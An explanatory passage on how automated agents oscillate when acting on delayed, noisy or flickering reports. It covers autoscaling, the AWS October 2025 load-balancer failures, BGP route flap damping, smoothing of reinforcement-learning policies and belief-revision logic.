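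| Minute | Servers running | Agent's reading | Agent's order | Servers running if the agent closes a quarter of the gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 60 | 60 | start 40 | 60 |
| 1 | 100 | 60 | start 40 | 70 |
| 2 | 140 | 100 | none | 80 |
| 3 | 140 | 140 | stop 40 | 88 |
| 4 | 100 | 140 | stop 40 | 93 |
| 5 | 60 | 100 | none | 96 |
| 6 | 60 | 60 | start 40 | 98 |

At minute 1 the service has the 100 servers it needs, but the agent still sees 60 and orders 40 more. The number of servers then swings between 60 and 140 indefinitely. The more cautious agent takes longer to add servers but never overshoots.

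If e is the surplus of servers and k the share of the gap that the agent closes, then

$$e_{t+1} = e_t - k\,e_{t-1}.$$

The swings die out if k is below 1, continue at the same size if it equals 1, and grow if it is larger. With readings that are d minutes old, the limit on k is

$$2\sin\!\left(\frac{\pi}{4d+2}\right).$$

This is 62% of the gap when readings are two minutes old and 28% when they are five minutes old. An agent working from old readings therefore has to make smaller corrections, or wait after each change until it can see the effect. Cooldowns in autoscaling are meant to ensure that wait.

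Other loops push steadily in one direction, like the retries that overwhelmed Cloudflare's dashboard. Closing a smaller share of the gap doesn't help in these loops, because each response makes the problem bigger.

### The AWS load balancers

Amazon Web Services (AWS), which rents out computing capacity, had several such loops in its Northern Virginia region on 20 October 2025. According to AWS's *Summary of the Amazon DynamoDB Service Disruption* (2025), its DynamoDB database service failed late the previous evening and recovered at 2:40 a.m. Pacific time, but the after-effects lasted into the afternoon.

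The system that manages AWS's physical servers needs a current lease, a kind of temporary registration, for each one before starting new virtual servers on it. Many leases had expired during the database failure. There were so many to renew that attempts timed out and went back into the queue, so the system made no progress. At 4:14 engineers limited the incoming work and began restarting some of the machines that handled it, which cleared the queues. By 5:28 all the leases were in place.

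A backlog then built up in the system that sends network settings to new virtual servers. This set off the load-balancer failures:

1. The health-checking system brought new servers into service before their network settings had fully arrived.
2. Some checks failed even though the load balancer's own machines, called nodes, and the servers behind them were healthy. The results alternated between failure and success.
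3. After a failure, the system removed the node or server from DNS, the internet's directory of addresses. After the next success, it put it back.
4. The alternating results gave the checking system more work, so it slowed down and its checks ran late.
5. The delays triggered automatic failover, which takes a whole availability zone (a separate group of data centres) out of use. In such a failover, AWS removes the zone's address from the load balancer's DNS entry.
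6. Load balancers that used several zones lost working capacity. If the remaining zones could not carry the traffic, connections failed.

AWS's monitoring detected the problem at 6:52. At 9:36 engineers switched off the automatic failover, all available healthy nodes came back into service, and the connection errors ended. New servers did not receive their network settings at normal speed until 10:36. The errors stopped an hour before the underlying fault was fully repaired, which suggests that by then the failover was doing more harm than the fault.

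Pausing a response in this way is also a good test of whether it is causing an oscillation. Another test is to change the delay, which would change the length of each cycle if the response is the cause, but not if an outside disturbance is. In the server example, swings of constant size take six minutes per cycle when readings are one minute old and ten minutes when they are two minutes old.

Engineers left the failover off until 2:09 p.m., so for four and a half hours the load balancers could not automatically move traffic away from any zone that really failed.

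Some responses were also harder to reverse than a DNS change. From 7:04, the failed checks led to the termination of servers used by Lambda, a service that runs customers' programs. AWS was still having trouble launching new servers, so it had to restrict some of Lambda's work, and Lambda did not have enough capacity again until 11:27.

The checking system also had the most work when its results were least stable. All Things Distributed's *Standing on the shoulders of giants* (2023), a reprint of an essay from Amazon, calls variability the biggest challenge in running highly reliable systems. It argues for "constant work", in which a component does the same amount of work in a crisis as on a quiet day. A health checker built this way would not slow down when its results started to alternate.

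### Capping an automatic response

AWS said it would add a "velocity control mechanism" to limit how much capacity one load balancer can remove when failed health checks cause a failover, but it did not give the limit. Suppose a load balancer has three zones, each able to serve 1,000 requests a second, and health checks report that two have failed. The table shows the requests served per second with and without a limit of one zone removed.

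| Traffic per second | Real state of the two zones | No cap | At most one zone removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,900 | healthy | 1,000 | 1,900 |
| 1,900 | failed | 1,000 | 950 |
| 900 | healthy | 900 | 900 |
| 900 | failed | 900 | 450 |

In heavy traffic, the cap saves 900 requests a second if the checks are wrong. If they are right, it loses only 50, because a single zone could not have carried the full load. In light traffic, the cap saves nothing and can lose half the requests. A better rule would let the agent remove capacity only if the remaining capacity can carry the current traffic, which allows one removal at 1,900 requests a second and two at 900.

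A cap on the rate of removal gives people time to step in. AWS's engineers switched off the failover 2 hours and 44 minutes after their monitoring detected the problem. A system that could remove 10% of its capacity an hour would have removed at most 27% in that time. A cap on the total removed protects the service however long the engineers take, so a designer may want both.

As a last resort, AWS's DNS service, Route 53, treats all the servers that could answer a request as healthy if every one of them looks unhealthy. Suppose three servers can each handle 100 requests a second and share a load of 240. If one fails its check, the other two get 120 each and may fail as well. If they do, Route 53 spreads the load over all three again. This prevents a total shutdown, but a cap would have taken effect before the two healthy servers failed.

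### Route flap damping

Internet routers have long had a more elaborate way of limiting their response to instability. Networks use a protocol called BGP to announce the blocks of addresses they can reach and to withdraw announcements for blocks they can no longer reach. *BGP Route Flap Damping* (Villamizar, Chandra and Govindan, 1998) describes how a flood of these changes can overload a router until it loses its connections to its neighbours. Other routers then have more changes to process and may fail in turn. In the worst case this becomes a lasting oscillation, which engineers had already observed.

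A fixed waiting time would need to last tens of minutes or hours to stop the flapping, and it would delay updates about stable routes just as much. Route flap damping instead gives each route a penalty that rises with every change and decays exponentially. A router stops using the route when the penalty exceeds one threshold and uses it again when the penalty falls below a lower one. Damping thus combines hysteresis with a holding time that depends on the route's recent history.

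*Making Route Flap Damping Usable* (Pelsser, Bush and colleagues, 2014) lists the default settings on Cisco routers. A route gets 1,000 penalty points when it is withdrawn and none when it is announced again, and the points halve every 15 minutes. The router suppresses the route at 2,000 points and reuses it at 750. No route stays suppressed for more than 60 minutes after it stabilises. Extreme Networks' manual *BGP4 Route Flap Dampening* gives the same half-life and thresholds.

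```
as t minutes pass:      penalty = penalty × 0.5^(t/15)
at each withdrawal:     penalty = penalty + 1000
if penalty > 2000:      stop using the route
if penalty < 750:       use the route again
```

If a network withdraws a route three times, a minute apart, and announces it again each time, the penalty develops like this:

| Minute | Penalty before the withdrawal | Penalty after it | Router's action |
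|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1,000 | use the route when it returns |
| 1 | 955 | 1,955 | use the route when it returns |
| 2 | 1,867 | 2,867 | suppress the route |
| 31 | 750 | no withdrawal | use the route again |

The suppression lasts for

$$15 \times \log_2\frac{2867}{750} \approx 29 \text{ minutes},$$

even if the route has been working perfectly since just after the third withdrawal. By contrast, a router with these settings would never suppress a route that fails once every 15 minutes, because half the penalty has gone by the time the next 1,000 points arrive.

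### How damping silenced stable routes

Route flap damping penalises routes that change often, on the assumption that they are unstable. *Route Flap Damping Exacerbates Internet Routing Convergence* (Mao, Govindan and colleagues, 2002) showed that a single failure can also produce many changes. When a network withdraws a route, other routers still have stored longer paths to the same destination through one another. They try these paths in turn, and announce them to their neighbours, before they find that none works.

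In one example, five routers are all connected to each other, and an outside router can reach them through only one. After a single withdrawal, the outside router receives three announcements, each with a longer path, and then a withdrawal. It adds 500 penalty points for each changed path and 1,000 for the withdrawal, for a total of almost 2,500. If the original route then returns, the outside router ignores it until the penalty has decayed, about 25 minutes after the withdrawal.

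In simulations of larger networks of this kind, the outside routers waited up to an hour for a route that had failed only once. With damping switched off, they got it back in less than 30 seconds. Mao and colleagues also searched one day of real routing records from January 2002 and found 8,533 sequences of lengthening paths that ended in a withdrawal and were long enough to trigger damping. They could not tell how many had done so.

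One proposed fix for suppressing routes that aren't flapping is to count a change only when its direction reverses. A router trying worse and worse paths moves steadily in one direction, whereas a flapping route goes back and forth. In simulations, this removed the false suppression, and a router needed at most eight extra messages to suppress a route that was flapping.

A meeting of North American network operators lost its connection this way, according to Randy Bush's *it was damp in belleview* (2007). The meeting had arranged two internet providers in case one failed. A router at one of them repeatedly dropped and restored the meeting's route, and other routers multiplied the changes. Several global providers then suppressed the meeting's addresses altogether, despite the second connection. RIPE, a European forum for network operators, had advised against this practice, called damping,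 the year before.

Pelsser and colleagues, including Bush, later recommended keeping the method but raising the suppression threshold to at least 6,000, or 12,000 for cautious operators. In their measurements, 3% of address blocks caused 36% of the messages at one router, so a router could suppress very few routes and still save a good deal of work. The table shows the results for one week in 2010. Its last column applies the earlier example of one withdrawal a minute to each threshold.

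| Suppression threshold | Address blocks suppressed | Share of all blocks | Messages, compared with no damping | Withdrawals needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2,000 | 43,342 | 13.16% | 53% | 3 |
| 6,000 | 4,352 | 1.32% | 81% | 7 |
| 12,000 | 720 | 0.22% | 89% | 17 |

Raising the threshold from 2,000 to 6,000 spared nine tenths of the blocks that had been suppressed, but lost more than half of the reduction in messages. Pelsser and colleagues also advised router makers not to change their defaults, in case this disrupted existing networks. An operator who switched damping on without adjusting the settings would therefore still get the old thresholds.

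In *BGP Beacons, Network Tomography, and Bayesian Computation to Locate Route Flap Damping*, Gray, Mosig and colleagues (2020) announced and withdrew test routes from seven sites and recorded where they disappeared. At least 9% of the networks they measured used damping, and replies from almost 50 operators suggested that about 60% of the networks using it kept the makers' default settings. In March 2026, ytti (2026) told an operators' mailing list that almost no one uses damping, and Bush (2026) replied with the 9% figure. *Those Annoying Noisy BGP Speakers*, from LACNIC, the internet registry for Latin America and the Caribbean, no longer recommends damping as standard.

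In the same message, ytti suggested that damping might be useful if it only lowered a router's preference for an unstable route. The router would then use the unstable route only if it had no steadier one. Under that rule, the operators' meeting would probably have stayed online.

### Making a healthy source look unstable

Any agent that ignores unstable sources lets an attacker silence an honest source. According to Pelsser and colleagues, it is well known that an attacker can create false flapping to get a victim's addresses suppressed. The attacker only has to interrupt a true report often enough and does not need to send a believable false one.

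With the classic settings, three interruptions a minute apart suppress a route for 29 minutes. After those three, one more every 18 minutes keeps the penalty above the reuse threshold of 750, so the route stays suppressed, although interruptions that far apart would never have triggered suppression by themselves. If the suppression threshold is raised to 6,000, an attacker needs seven interruptions to trigger suppression, but one every 18 minutes is still enough to prolong it because the reuse threshold has not changed.

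If an agent with three redundant sensors permanently rejects any that oscillates, an attacker who can disturb two of them leaves it relying on the third alone. Keeping the rejected sensors in reserve would let the agent use them again if the third also started giving odd readings.

### Acting on an old copy

In the server example, the agent ordered too many servers because its count was out of date. Databases that keep several copies of the data can cause the same mistake, because they take time to update every copy. An agent changes one copy, reads another that has not been updated (a stale read), concludes that the change failed and makes it again.

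The harm from repeating a correction depends on how the agent words it. If a stock count is 7 and should be 10, sending "set the count to 10" twice does no damage, but sending "add 3" twice leaves the count at 13. The agent may then repeat the next correction too, subtracting 3 twice and returning the count to 7.

A related mistake started the AWS outage. Programs called Enactors update the DNS entries for DynamoDB according to successive plans. Before applying a plan, an Enactor checks once that the plan is newer than the one in place. On the night of 19 October, one Enactor made this check and then ran into long delays. Meanwhile, a faster Enactor applied a much newer plan. When the slow Enactor reached DynamoDB's main entry, it relied on its old check and replaced the newer plan with its own.

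The faster Enactor then deleted the old plan in a routine clean-up, which left the entry with no addresses. The deletion also blocked all the Enactors from applying further plans, so engineers had to repair the entry by hand. AWS switched off this automation worldwide until it could fix the fault and add protections against incorrect plans.

The check would have worked if the Enactor had made it at the moment of writing, as one step that no other program could interrupt:

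```
replace the current plan only if the new plan's number is higher
```

Version numbers also help an agent that reads its own changes back. If its last change produced version 12 and a copy returns version 11, the agent can tell that the copy is out of date and can wait or read another copy.

When readings have no version numbers, the agent can keep a list of changes whose effects it has not yet seen. At minute 1 in the server example, it would add the 40 servers it had just ordered to the reading of 60, get 100 and order nothing more. But if those 40 servers failed to start, an agent that kept counting them would never order replacements. The agent should therefore remove each order from the list once the servers have had ample time to start and appear in the readings.

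## Trained control policies under noisy or flickering observations

In reinforcement learning, an agent learns by trial and error which actions bring the most reward, a number it receives as it acts. The result is a policy, usually a neural network, that turns each observation into an action.

Nobody writes thresholds or waiting times into such a network, and its actions often jitter. *Addressing Action Oscillations through Learning Policy Inertia* (Chen, Tang and colleagues, 2021) describes a program that plays the video game Pong well but needlessly shakes its bat up and down, and a simulated car that keeps alternating between changing lane and changing speed. The paper measures this with the action oscillation ratio, the share of steps at which the action differs from the one before. In the first door example, the agent that followed every reading would score 7 out of 12, or 58%, and the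 agent that waited for two matching readings would score 8%. The ratio counts necessary changes too, so an agent that never reacted to anything would get the best possible score, 0%.

A policy can also oscillate during training, which is a separate problem. Schaul, Barreto and colleagues (2022), in *The Phenomenon of Policy Churn*, found that a single update to a standard game-playing network changed its preferred action in about 10% of game situations. The median guess among more than 50 specialists they surveyed was that a change of that size would take 1,000 updates. Bertsekas (2018), in *Feature-Based Aggregation and Deep Reinforcement Learning*, lists "policy oscillations and chattering" among the reasons some training methods fail to settle. This oscillation stops when training ends because the network no longer changes, but the finished policy can still jitter whenever its observations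 do.

### Why a trained policy amplifies jitter

The sensitivity L of a policy (its Lipschitz constant) is the largest ratio between a change in its action and the change in the observation that caused it. If an observation swings by A, the action can swing by up to

$$L \times A.$$

Suppose a car's steering command runs from −1 to 1 and its policy has a sensitivity of 20 per metre. If the car's measured position in the lane wobbles by 2 centimetres, the command can swing by 0.4, a fifth of its full range.

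Training tends to produce high sensitivity because the usual reward doesn't penalize it. *Regularizing Action Policies for Smooth Control with Reinforcement Learning* (Mysore, Mabsout and colleagues, 2020) shows this on a noiseless task with an obvious solution. The agent observes its distance from a target and should move by exactly that distance, which is a sensitivity of 1. The trained agents instead learned a nearly all-or-nothing response, pushing hard one way or the other, and oscillated around the target. *Redesigning Regularization for Effective Policy Smoothing* (Kobayashi and Yamanaka, 2026) attributes part of the problem to errors in the estimates of future reward used to train the policy, which can push it towards extreme actions.

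If a policy chooses from a list of actions, an arbitrarily small wobble can be enough. Suppose a car gives "stay in lane" a score of 5 and "overtake" a score of

$$5 + \frac{\text{gap} - 30}{100},$$

where the gap is measured in metres, and it takes the action with the higher score. If the reading alternates between 29.9 and 30.1 metres, the score for overtaking alternates between 4.999 and 5.001, and the car changes its action at every step. Either action would be fine if the car kept to it. The scores come from training on clean readings, so they do not include the harm done by starting and abandoning an overtake several times a second.

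Mysore and colleagues tried filtering the actions of a well-trained network, as in a conventional control system. Of the several filters they tried, two caused slight overshoot and oscillation, and a third made the agent lose control completely. The network had learned how the system responds to its commands, and the filters changed that response. They had some success training simple agents with the filter in place and a history of earlier states as extra input, but could not make this work on a drone.

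### Penalising changes of action

Mysore and colleagues proposed changing the training instead. Their method, CAPS, subtracts two penalties from the usual training objective J:

$$J_{\text{CAPS}} = J - \lambda_T\,\lVert \pi(s_t)-\pi(s_{t+1})\rVert - \lambda_S\,\lVert \pi(s_t)-\pi(\bar{s}_t)\rVert.$$

Here π(s) is the policy's action in state s, and the weights λ set the strength of each penalty. The temporal penalty compares the actions at two successive steps to discourage abrupt changes along the path the agent takes. The spatial penalty compares the action in s with the action in s̄, a copy of s that the training program alters slightly by adding random noise, to discourage sensitivity to errors in any direction.

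They tested the method on a real drone that had to rotate at the speeds a pilot commanded. The smoothness score below rises with the strength and frequency of oscillations in the motor commands, so a lower score means smoother commands.

| Controller | Tracking error (degrees per second) | Current (amps) | Smoothness score (× 1,000) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conventional, no learning | 5.01 | 8.07 | 0.4 |
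| Neuroflight, an earlier trained policy | 5.19 | 22.87 | 4.3 |
| Temporal penalty only | 7.82 | 7.59 | 1.10 |
| Spatial penalty only | 14.85 | 4.59 | 0.37 |
| Both penalties (CAPS) | 9.28 | 4.86 | 0.16 |

Compared with Neuroflight, CAPS cut the current by 79% but raised the tracking error by 79%. The two also had different rewards, so the penalties may not account for the whole difference. In simulation, the effect on reward varied by task. On a pendulum, one algorithm's smoothness score improved by 85%, but its reward fell from −146 to −188 because the agent took longer to reach its goal. On a four-legged walker, average rewards rose with all four algorithms tested.

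A designer could also put the penalty into the reward, which is simpler but less reliable. Chen and colleagues deducted 0.05 for every change of action in two driving tasks. This reduced oscillation on a two-way road but backfired at an intersection, where the car earned a reward only on arrival. The researchers suspect that the frequent small deductions drowned out the rare reward, so the agent learned a poor strategy.

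Later methods try to smooth the policy without making it sluggish everywhere. *L2C2* (2022) applies the spatial penalty only to states about as far away as the agent moves in one step. Kobayashi and Yamanaka found that the original version often smoothed too little, partly because it averaged the penalty over all states when a few very sensitive ones needed most of the correction. Their new version prioritizes those states, and it made a four-legged robot walk more smoothly and use less energy. *Enhancing Control Policy Smoothness by Aligning Actions with Predictions from Preceding States* (Kwak and Hwang, 2026) trains a policy to keep each action close to the one it would have predicted a step earlier.

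Ahn, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting Temporal Regularization for Smooth Control in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, drop the spatial penalty. They prove that the temporal penalty has some of the same effect. If two states can lead to the same next state, the penalty pulls both their actions towards the action in that next state, and therefore towards each other. For example, if each is within 0.1 of that action, they differ by at most 0.2. Nearby states often lead to the same next states, so the penalty also makes the policy less sensitive to small observation errors.

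CATS raises the smoothness penalty gradually from zero during training, so the agent first learns the task and then learns to do it smoothly. On a simulated four-legged walker, an agent trained this way earned a reward of 4,251, compared with 3,656 with no penalty and 2,572 with the full penalty throughout. Across five tasks and two learning algorithms, CATS improved the smoothness score by an average of 63%.

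Ahn and colleagues then added noise that the agents had not encountered in training. The table shows the results for a one-legged hopping robot trained with SAC, a standard algorithm. The noise level is the largest error in each reading, as a multiple of that reading's normal spread.

| Noise level | Reward, SAC | Reward, CATS | Smoothness score, SAC | Smoothness score, CATS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
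| 0 | 2,656 | 3,046 | 1.51 | 0.26 |
| 0.1 | 2,624 | 2,880 | 2.20 | 0.59 |
| 0.3 | 1,777 | 2,488 | 2.59 | 1.16 |
| 0.5 | 1,114 | 1,846 | 2.50 | 1.43 |

CATS was better than the ordinary policy at every noise level, but the strongest noise made it almost as jittery as the ordinary policy was with perfect observations. In one set of tests with a two-legged walker, CAPS was slightly smoother than CATS at noise levels of 0.3 and above, which suggests that an explicit spatial penalty can still help when noise is heavy.

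A test on a real robot arm shows how much jitter can hurt performance. The arm had to hold its hand within 10 centimetres of a target for one second. In simulation, the ordinary policy, CAPS and CATS all succeeded every time. On the real arm, the ordinary policy succeeded at 3 of 36 targets, CAPS at 18 and CATS at 26. Ahn and colleagues had left out other common aids, such as varying the simulated physics during training, so the ordinary policy was a weak baseline. Precision also remained poor, with CATS staying within 5 centimetres at only six targets.

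### Policy inertia

Penalties of this kind suit actions that vary continuously, such as a motor's speed. For policies that choose from a list, Chen and colleagues proposed a Policy Inertia Controller, a second network that decides how strongly the agent should favour repeating its last action. The final policy is a mixture:

$$\pi(\cdot \mid s_t, a_{t-1}) = \mu\,\delta(a_{t-1}) + (1-\mu)\,\pi_{\text{core}}(\cdot \mid s_t).$$

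The agent repeats its last action with probability μ and otherwise follows the core policy. If the core policy picks each of two actions half the time, setting μ to 0.8 cuts the chance of a switch at any step from 50% to 10%. But if the situation really changes and the core policy now always picks the other action, the agent has only a 20% chance of switching at each step, so it switches at the fifth step on average instead of the first.

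A fixed μ would therefore act like a random holding time. The controller avoids much of this delay by choosing a new μ at each step from the current state and the last action. In one simulated drive, the core policy favoured a needless lane change at step 12, but a high μ kept the car going straight. At step 24, a lane change was useful, and μ was low enough to allow it. Training alternates between the two networks, and both learn from the ordinary reward, without a penalty for switching.

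In four driving tasks and four Atari video games, the agents with inertia changed their actions less often than two standard algorithms, DQN and SAC, and earned similar rewards. The reduction was largest compared with SAC, which varies its actions to explore, so some of the oscillation that inertia removed was not a response to the observations. The benefit was also greater in heavier traffic. Setting a high minimum for μ reduced oscillation further but also lowered the reward.

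Chen and colleagues also prove that for any core policy there is some μ that makes oscillation no worse and reward no lower. This guarantees little, because setting μ to zero everywhere leaves the core policy unchanged and meets both conditions. The evidence for inertia comes from the experiments, which did not add noise to the observations.

*Masked Generative Policy for Robotic Control* (2025) takes the idea further with a robot policy that continues with a whole plan, instead of a single action, when an observation is missing. The paper tests it on ten simulated tasks, withholding observations at random. The policies used for comparison hold still until the next observation arrives. The new policy remained robust as the share of missing observations rose from 35% to 70%, but even at 70%, a gap lasts only 3.3 steps on average. Over a longer gap, the robot could keep reaching for an object's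 old position after somebody has moved it.

### Memory for missing observations

Smoothing and inertia limit how fast an action changes, but neither gives the agent information that the current observation lacks. A recurrent network can supply some of that information because it carries a set of numbers from each step to the next. In principle, it can learn to do roughly what the hidden Markov filter does without anyone specifying a switching rate or an error rate.

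Hausknecht and Stone (2015), in *Deep Recurrent Q-Learning for Partially Observable MDPs*, tested agents on Atari games in which each frame had a 50% chance of being blanked. In Pong, an agent with a recurrent network won by 12.1 points on average, while one without lost by 9.9. The non-recurrent agent received the last ten frames together as input, so both agents had access to the same stretch of history but used it differently.

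Pong was an exception. Across ten flickering games, the recurrent network had no consistent advantage over the non-recurrent one, and in the shooting game Beam Rider it scored 618, compared with 1,686 for the non-recurrent network. Memory also didn't fully make up for the missing frames. In Frostbite, a game of jumping between ice floes, the recurrent agent scored 2,875 when it trained and played with every frame, but only 414 when half the frames were blank in both training and play.

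Fan and Obst (2026) separate the effect of memory more cleanly than earlier work in *Linear Recurrent Memory Suffices to Distil a World-Model Policy*. They had a simulated robot arm defend a goal in air hockey while its tracking of the puck cut out for up to 400 milliseconds, or 20 control steps. They designed most of the shots in pairs that reach nearly the same point when the tracking stops but then head for opposite sides of the goal, so an agent without memory cannot tell them apart at that moment.

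With uninterrupted tracking, a policy with memory saved 99.6% of shots and one without memory saved 90.7%. When tracking stopped for 400 milliseconds, they saved 96.9% and 33.3%. The two policies also differed in other ways, so Fan and Obst tested the effect of memory more directly by erasing the first policy's memory at the moment tracking stopped. Its save rate fell from 96.0% to 50.2%.

A small network with a simple memory, 64 stored numbers updated by a linear rule, saved 98.3% of shots, about as many as more complex recurrent networks. A network that received the last ten observations saved 86.0%, because its record of the puck ran out after 200 milliseconds. Fan and Obst think the linear rule was enough because a hidden puck keeps sliding predictably. They expect more complex memory to be necessary when something hidden can change its behaviour, as an opponent can.

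A policy with memory can fail to use it. According to *SmoLSTM* (2026), a robot that learns by copying demonstrations receives so much new information at each step that it learns to respond to the current observation alone. *SmoLSTM* counters this by blanking the entire observation at a random 15% of training steps, which leaves memory as the only source of information at those steps. In six tasks in *World Model Robustness via Surprise Recognition* (2025), agents that trained with randomly masked inputs learned more slowly at first but ended with similar or slightly better scores.

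Most of these tests involve observations that are obviously missing. A blank Atari screen looks unlike anything in the normal game, and the air-hockey robot received a signal that told it whether the puck was visible. *From Pixels to Cooperation* (2025) also tested missing input. When one agent's audio dropped to zero for half of all steps, success fell only from 91.4% to 85.2%. A sensor that flips between two plausible values gives no such obvious sign of a fault, so an agent that has learned to fill gaps may not have learned to doubt what it observes.

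### When the flicker differs from training

Hausknecht and Stone also tested agents trained on clear games by blanking some of the frames during play. Both kinds of agent did much worse, but the recurrent ones kept more of their original score at every rate of flicker. In the reverse experiment, a recurrent agent trained on Pong with half the frames blank played better as fewer frames were blanked, and almost perfectly when none were. A designer who doesn't know how often observations will go missing may therefore do better to train with too much flicker than too little.

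The length of the gaps matters as well as their number. If a training program blanks the observation at each step independently with a probability of 15%, a run of five blank steps begins at only about one step in 15,000, and a run of 20, the length of the air-hockey interruptions, almost never occurs. But a loose cable or an obstructed camera produces long runs like these. *MEMBOT* (2025) notes that few studies focus on sensor dropout, and that most either assume steady but noisy observations or use artificial noise without lasting outages.

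Fan and Obst also included a longer outage of 500 milliseconds. The recurrent networks they had trained to imitate their original policy still saved 94–96% of all shots, but the linear network did worse on some shots than this average suggests. It saved every paired shot, while its save rate on the remaining shots fell from 91.6% at 400 milliseconds to 71.1% at 500. There were only 45 of those remaining shots, so the size of the drop is uncertain.

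They also added errors of about 5 millimetres to the visible puck positions, without retraining the networks. With a 400-millisecond interruption, the linear network still saved 98.5% of shots, while a standard recurrent network with over eight times as many parameters in its memory fell from 96.8% to 92.9%. Two networks that perform equally well under training conditions can respond differently to a new disturbance, which a designer would discover only by testing for it.

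### Worst-case errors

Random noise is a mild test because most of it points in directions that hardly affect the action. Suppose a policy has 100 inputs, with a total error of size A across them. An attacker who knows the policy can choose the combination of small input changes that affects the action most, and move the action by nearly L × A. If the policy responds roughly in proportion to its inputs, a random error of the same size typically moves the action about a tenth as far, because the effect shrinks with the square root of the number of inputs. *Improve Robustness of Reinforcement Learning against Observation Perturbations* (2023) notes that neural networks are especially vulnerable when they have very many inputs, as with images.

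Limiting L protects against both kinds of error. A penalty encourages low sensitivity only in the states that come up in training, whereas some network structures keep L below a chosen limit everywhere. If a policy picks the highest-scoring action and no score can move by more than L × A, an attacker cannot change the choice while the best action leads by more than 2 × L × A. The gap between two thresholds must exceed twice the largest error for the same reason.

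*On Robust Reinforcement Learning with Lipschitz-Bounded Policy Networks* (2024) applies such a limit to a policy that swings a pendulum up and balances it. Under attack, the limited policy kept the pendulum upright with only slight oscillation, while an unrestricted policy could not keep it upright. But swinging a pendulum up works best with abrupt changes of force, so too strict a limit rules out every good policy. CATS restricts the policy less, but Ahn and colleagues tested it only against random noise, so their results do not show how it would perform under attack.

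Low sensitivity also does not protect against a constant false reading. If an attacker adds a constant half-metre error to a car's measured position, even a perfectly smooth policy will steer the car half a metre out of position.

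## Rules for revising beliefs when reports contradict each other

Many reports are statements, such as "the file exists" or "the pump is running". An agent can't average two statements that contradict each other, and it often lacks the error rates needed to calculate a probability. It still needs a rule for deciding which statements to believe and which to give up. Logicians call this problem belief revision.

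The standard theory is AGM, named after Carlos Alchourrón, Peter Gärdenfors and David Makinson, who published it in 1985. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Logic of Belief Revision* (2006), the theory treats an agent's beliefs as a set of sentences. When a report arrives, the agent should accept it, stay consistent and change as little as possible. The theory has six basic postulates:

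- Closure: the agent believes everything that follows logically from its beliefs.
- Success: it believes the new report.
- Inclusion: it adds nothing beyond what follows from the report and its old beliefs together.
- Vacuity: if the report does not contradict its old beliefs, it keeps them all and adds the report.
- Consistency: its new beliefs do not contradict each other, unless the report contradicts itself.
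- Extensionality: two reports that are logically equivalent have the same effect.

Two further postulates deal with reports that combine several claims.

Suppose an agent believes that the door is closed, that the heating is on, and that the room is warm whenever both are true, so it also believes the room is warm. Then a thermometer reports that the room is cold. The agent has to accept this and give up at least one of its three original beliefs, but the postulates do not determine which. To choose, it needs a ranking of how firmly it holds each belief, which Gärdenfors called epistemic entrenchment. General laws usually rank above single facts. If the agent also trusts the heating controls more than the door sensor, it gives up the belief that the door is closed and concludes that the door is open.

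The six postulates enforce minimal change only weakly. An agent that dropped all its other beliefs whenever a report contradicted one of them would still satisfy all six.

### Why the last report always wins

AGM covers a single revision. Darwiche and Pearl (1997), in *On the Logic of Iterated Belief Revision*, argue that it permits "improper responses to sequences of observations", and add four postulates for an agent that receives one report and then another:

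- C1: if the second report implies the first, the agent ends up with the beliefs that the second alone would have given it.
- C2: the same holds if the second report contradicts the first.
- C3: if the second report alone would make the agent believe the first, it still believes the first after receiving both.
- C4: if the second report alone would not make the agent reject the first, receiving both does not make it do so either.

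These postulates apply to the agent's whole state S, which includes its ranking as well as its beliefs. If S ∗ r is the state after report r, and Bel(S) is the set of beliefs in state S, then C1 and C2 together give

$$\text{Bel}((S * a) * b) = \text{Bel}(S * b)$$

whenever b implies a or contradicts it.

Now suppose that a flapping source sends n reports, each of them either "p" or "not p". The last report either repeats the one before it, and so implies it, or contradicts it. Either way, deleting the second-to-last report makes no difference to the agent's final beliefs. The last report then stands next to an earlier one, which it also either repeats or contradicts, so the agent can delete that one too. Continuing back to the first report gives

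$$\text{Bel}(S * r_1 * r_2 * \dots * r_n) = \text{Bel}(S * r_n).$$

A hundred reports of "open" followed by one of "closed" therefore leave the agent with the same beliefs as the one report of "closed" would alone. The agent has to adopt each new report, and its beliefs don't record the source's reversals. Boutilier, Friedman and Halpern point out in *Belief Revision with Unreliable Observations* that Success alone makes the agent believe the latest report about p, however many earlier reports contradicted it. C1 and C2 extend this to everything else the agent believes.

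The ranking could keep some record of the reversals, but that record cannot affect the agent's beliefs after any later report that settles p. The revision rule that Darwiche and Pearl gave as an example keeps no such record. According to Friedman and Halpern's *Belief Revision*, a report that the agent already believes changes nothing under this rule, and the agent believes any other report with the lowest possible firmness. After the first reversal, an agent with this rule alternates between two states.

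A ranking is necessary because C2 conflicts with AGM if an agent's beliefs alone determine how it revises them. Suppose one agent knows nothing and another knows only that the door is open or the light is on. Both learn that the door is open and the light is on, so they now have the same beliefs. Then both learn that the door is closed. By C2, the first should believe only that the door is closed, while the second should also believe that the light is on. Michael Freund and Daniel Lehmann found the conflict, and Darwiche and Pearl avoided it by applying their postulates to states.

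### How flapping spreads to other beliefs

A source that keeps reversing its reports can also disturb beliefs about things it doesn't report on. In a rule by Craig Boutilier, the agent ranks possible situations by plausibility and believes whatever is true in all the top-ranked ones. When a report arrives, the agent moves the most plausible situations that fit it to the top and leaves the rest in order. The table shows an agent that starts with no opinions and has one sensor for the door and another for the light.

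| Report | Situations, most plausible first | Agent believes |
|---|---|---|
| Door open | door open; door closed | door open |
| Light on | door open and light on; door open and light off; door closed | door open, light on |
| Door closed | door closed; door open and light on; door open and light off | door closed |
| Door open | door open and light on; door closed; door open and light off | door open, light on |
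| Door closed | door closed; door open and light on; door open and light off | door closed |

The light sensor reported only once, yet the agent loses and regains its belief about the light each time the door sensor flips.

Darwiche and Pearl objected to this rule with a similar example, but their own postulates permit it. *Parallel Belief Revision* (Delgrande and Jin, 2012) describes a stricter postulate by Jin and Thielscher that rules it out. Under that postulate, an agent keeps a fact it has learned when a later report arrives, unless that report alone would have made the agent reject the fact.

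C2 also causes a loss that this postulate does not prevent. In an example that Delgrande and Jin discuss, an agent learns from one report that a circuit's adder and multiplier both work, and then from another that the adder does not. The second report contradicts the first as a whole, so C2 requires the agent to stop believing that the multiplier works too, if it had no other reason to believe it. If the first report had contained a trillion facts, correcting one would likewise make the agent give up all the rest.

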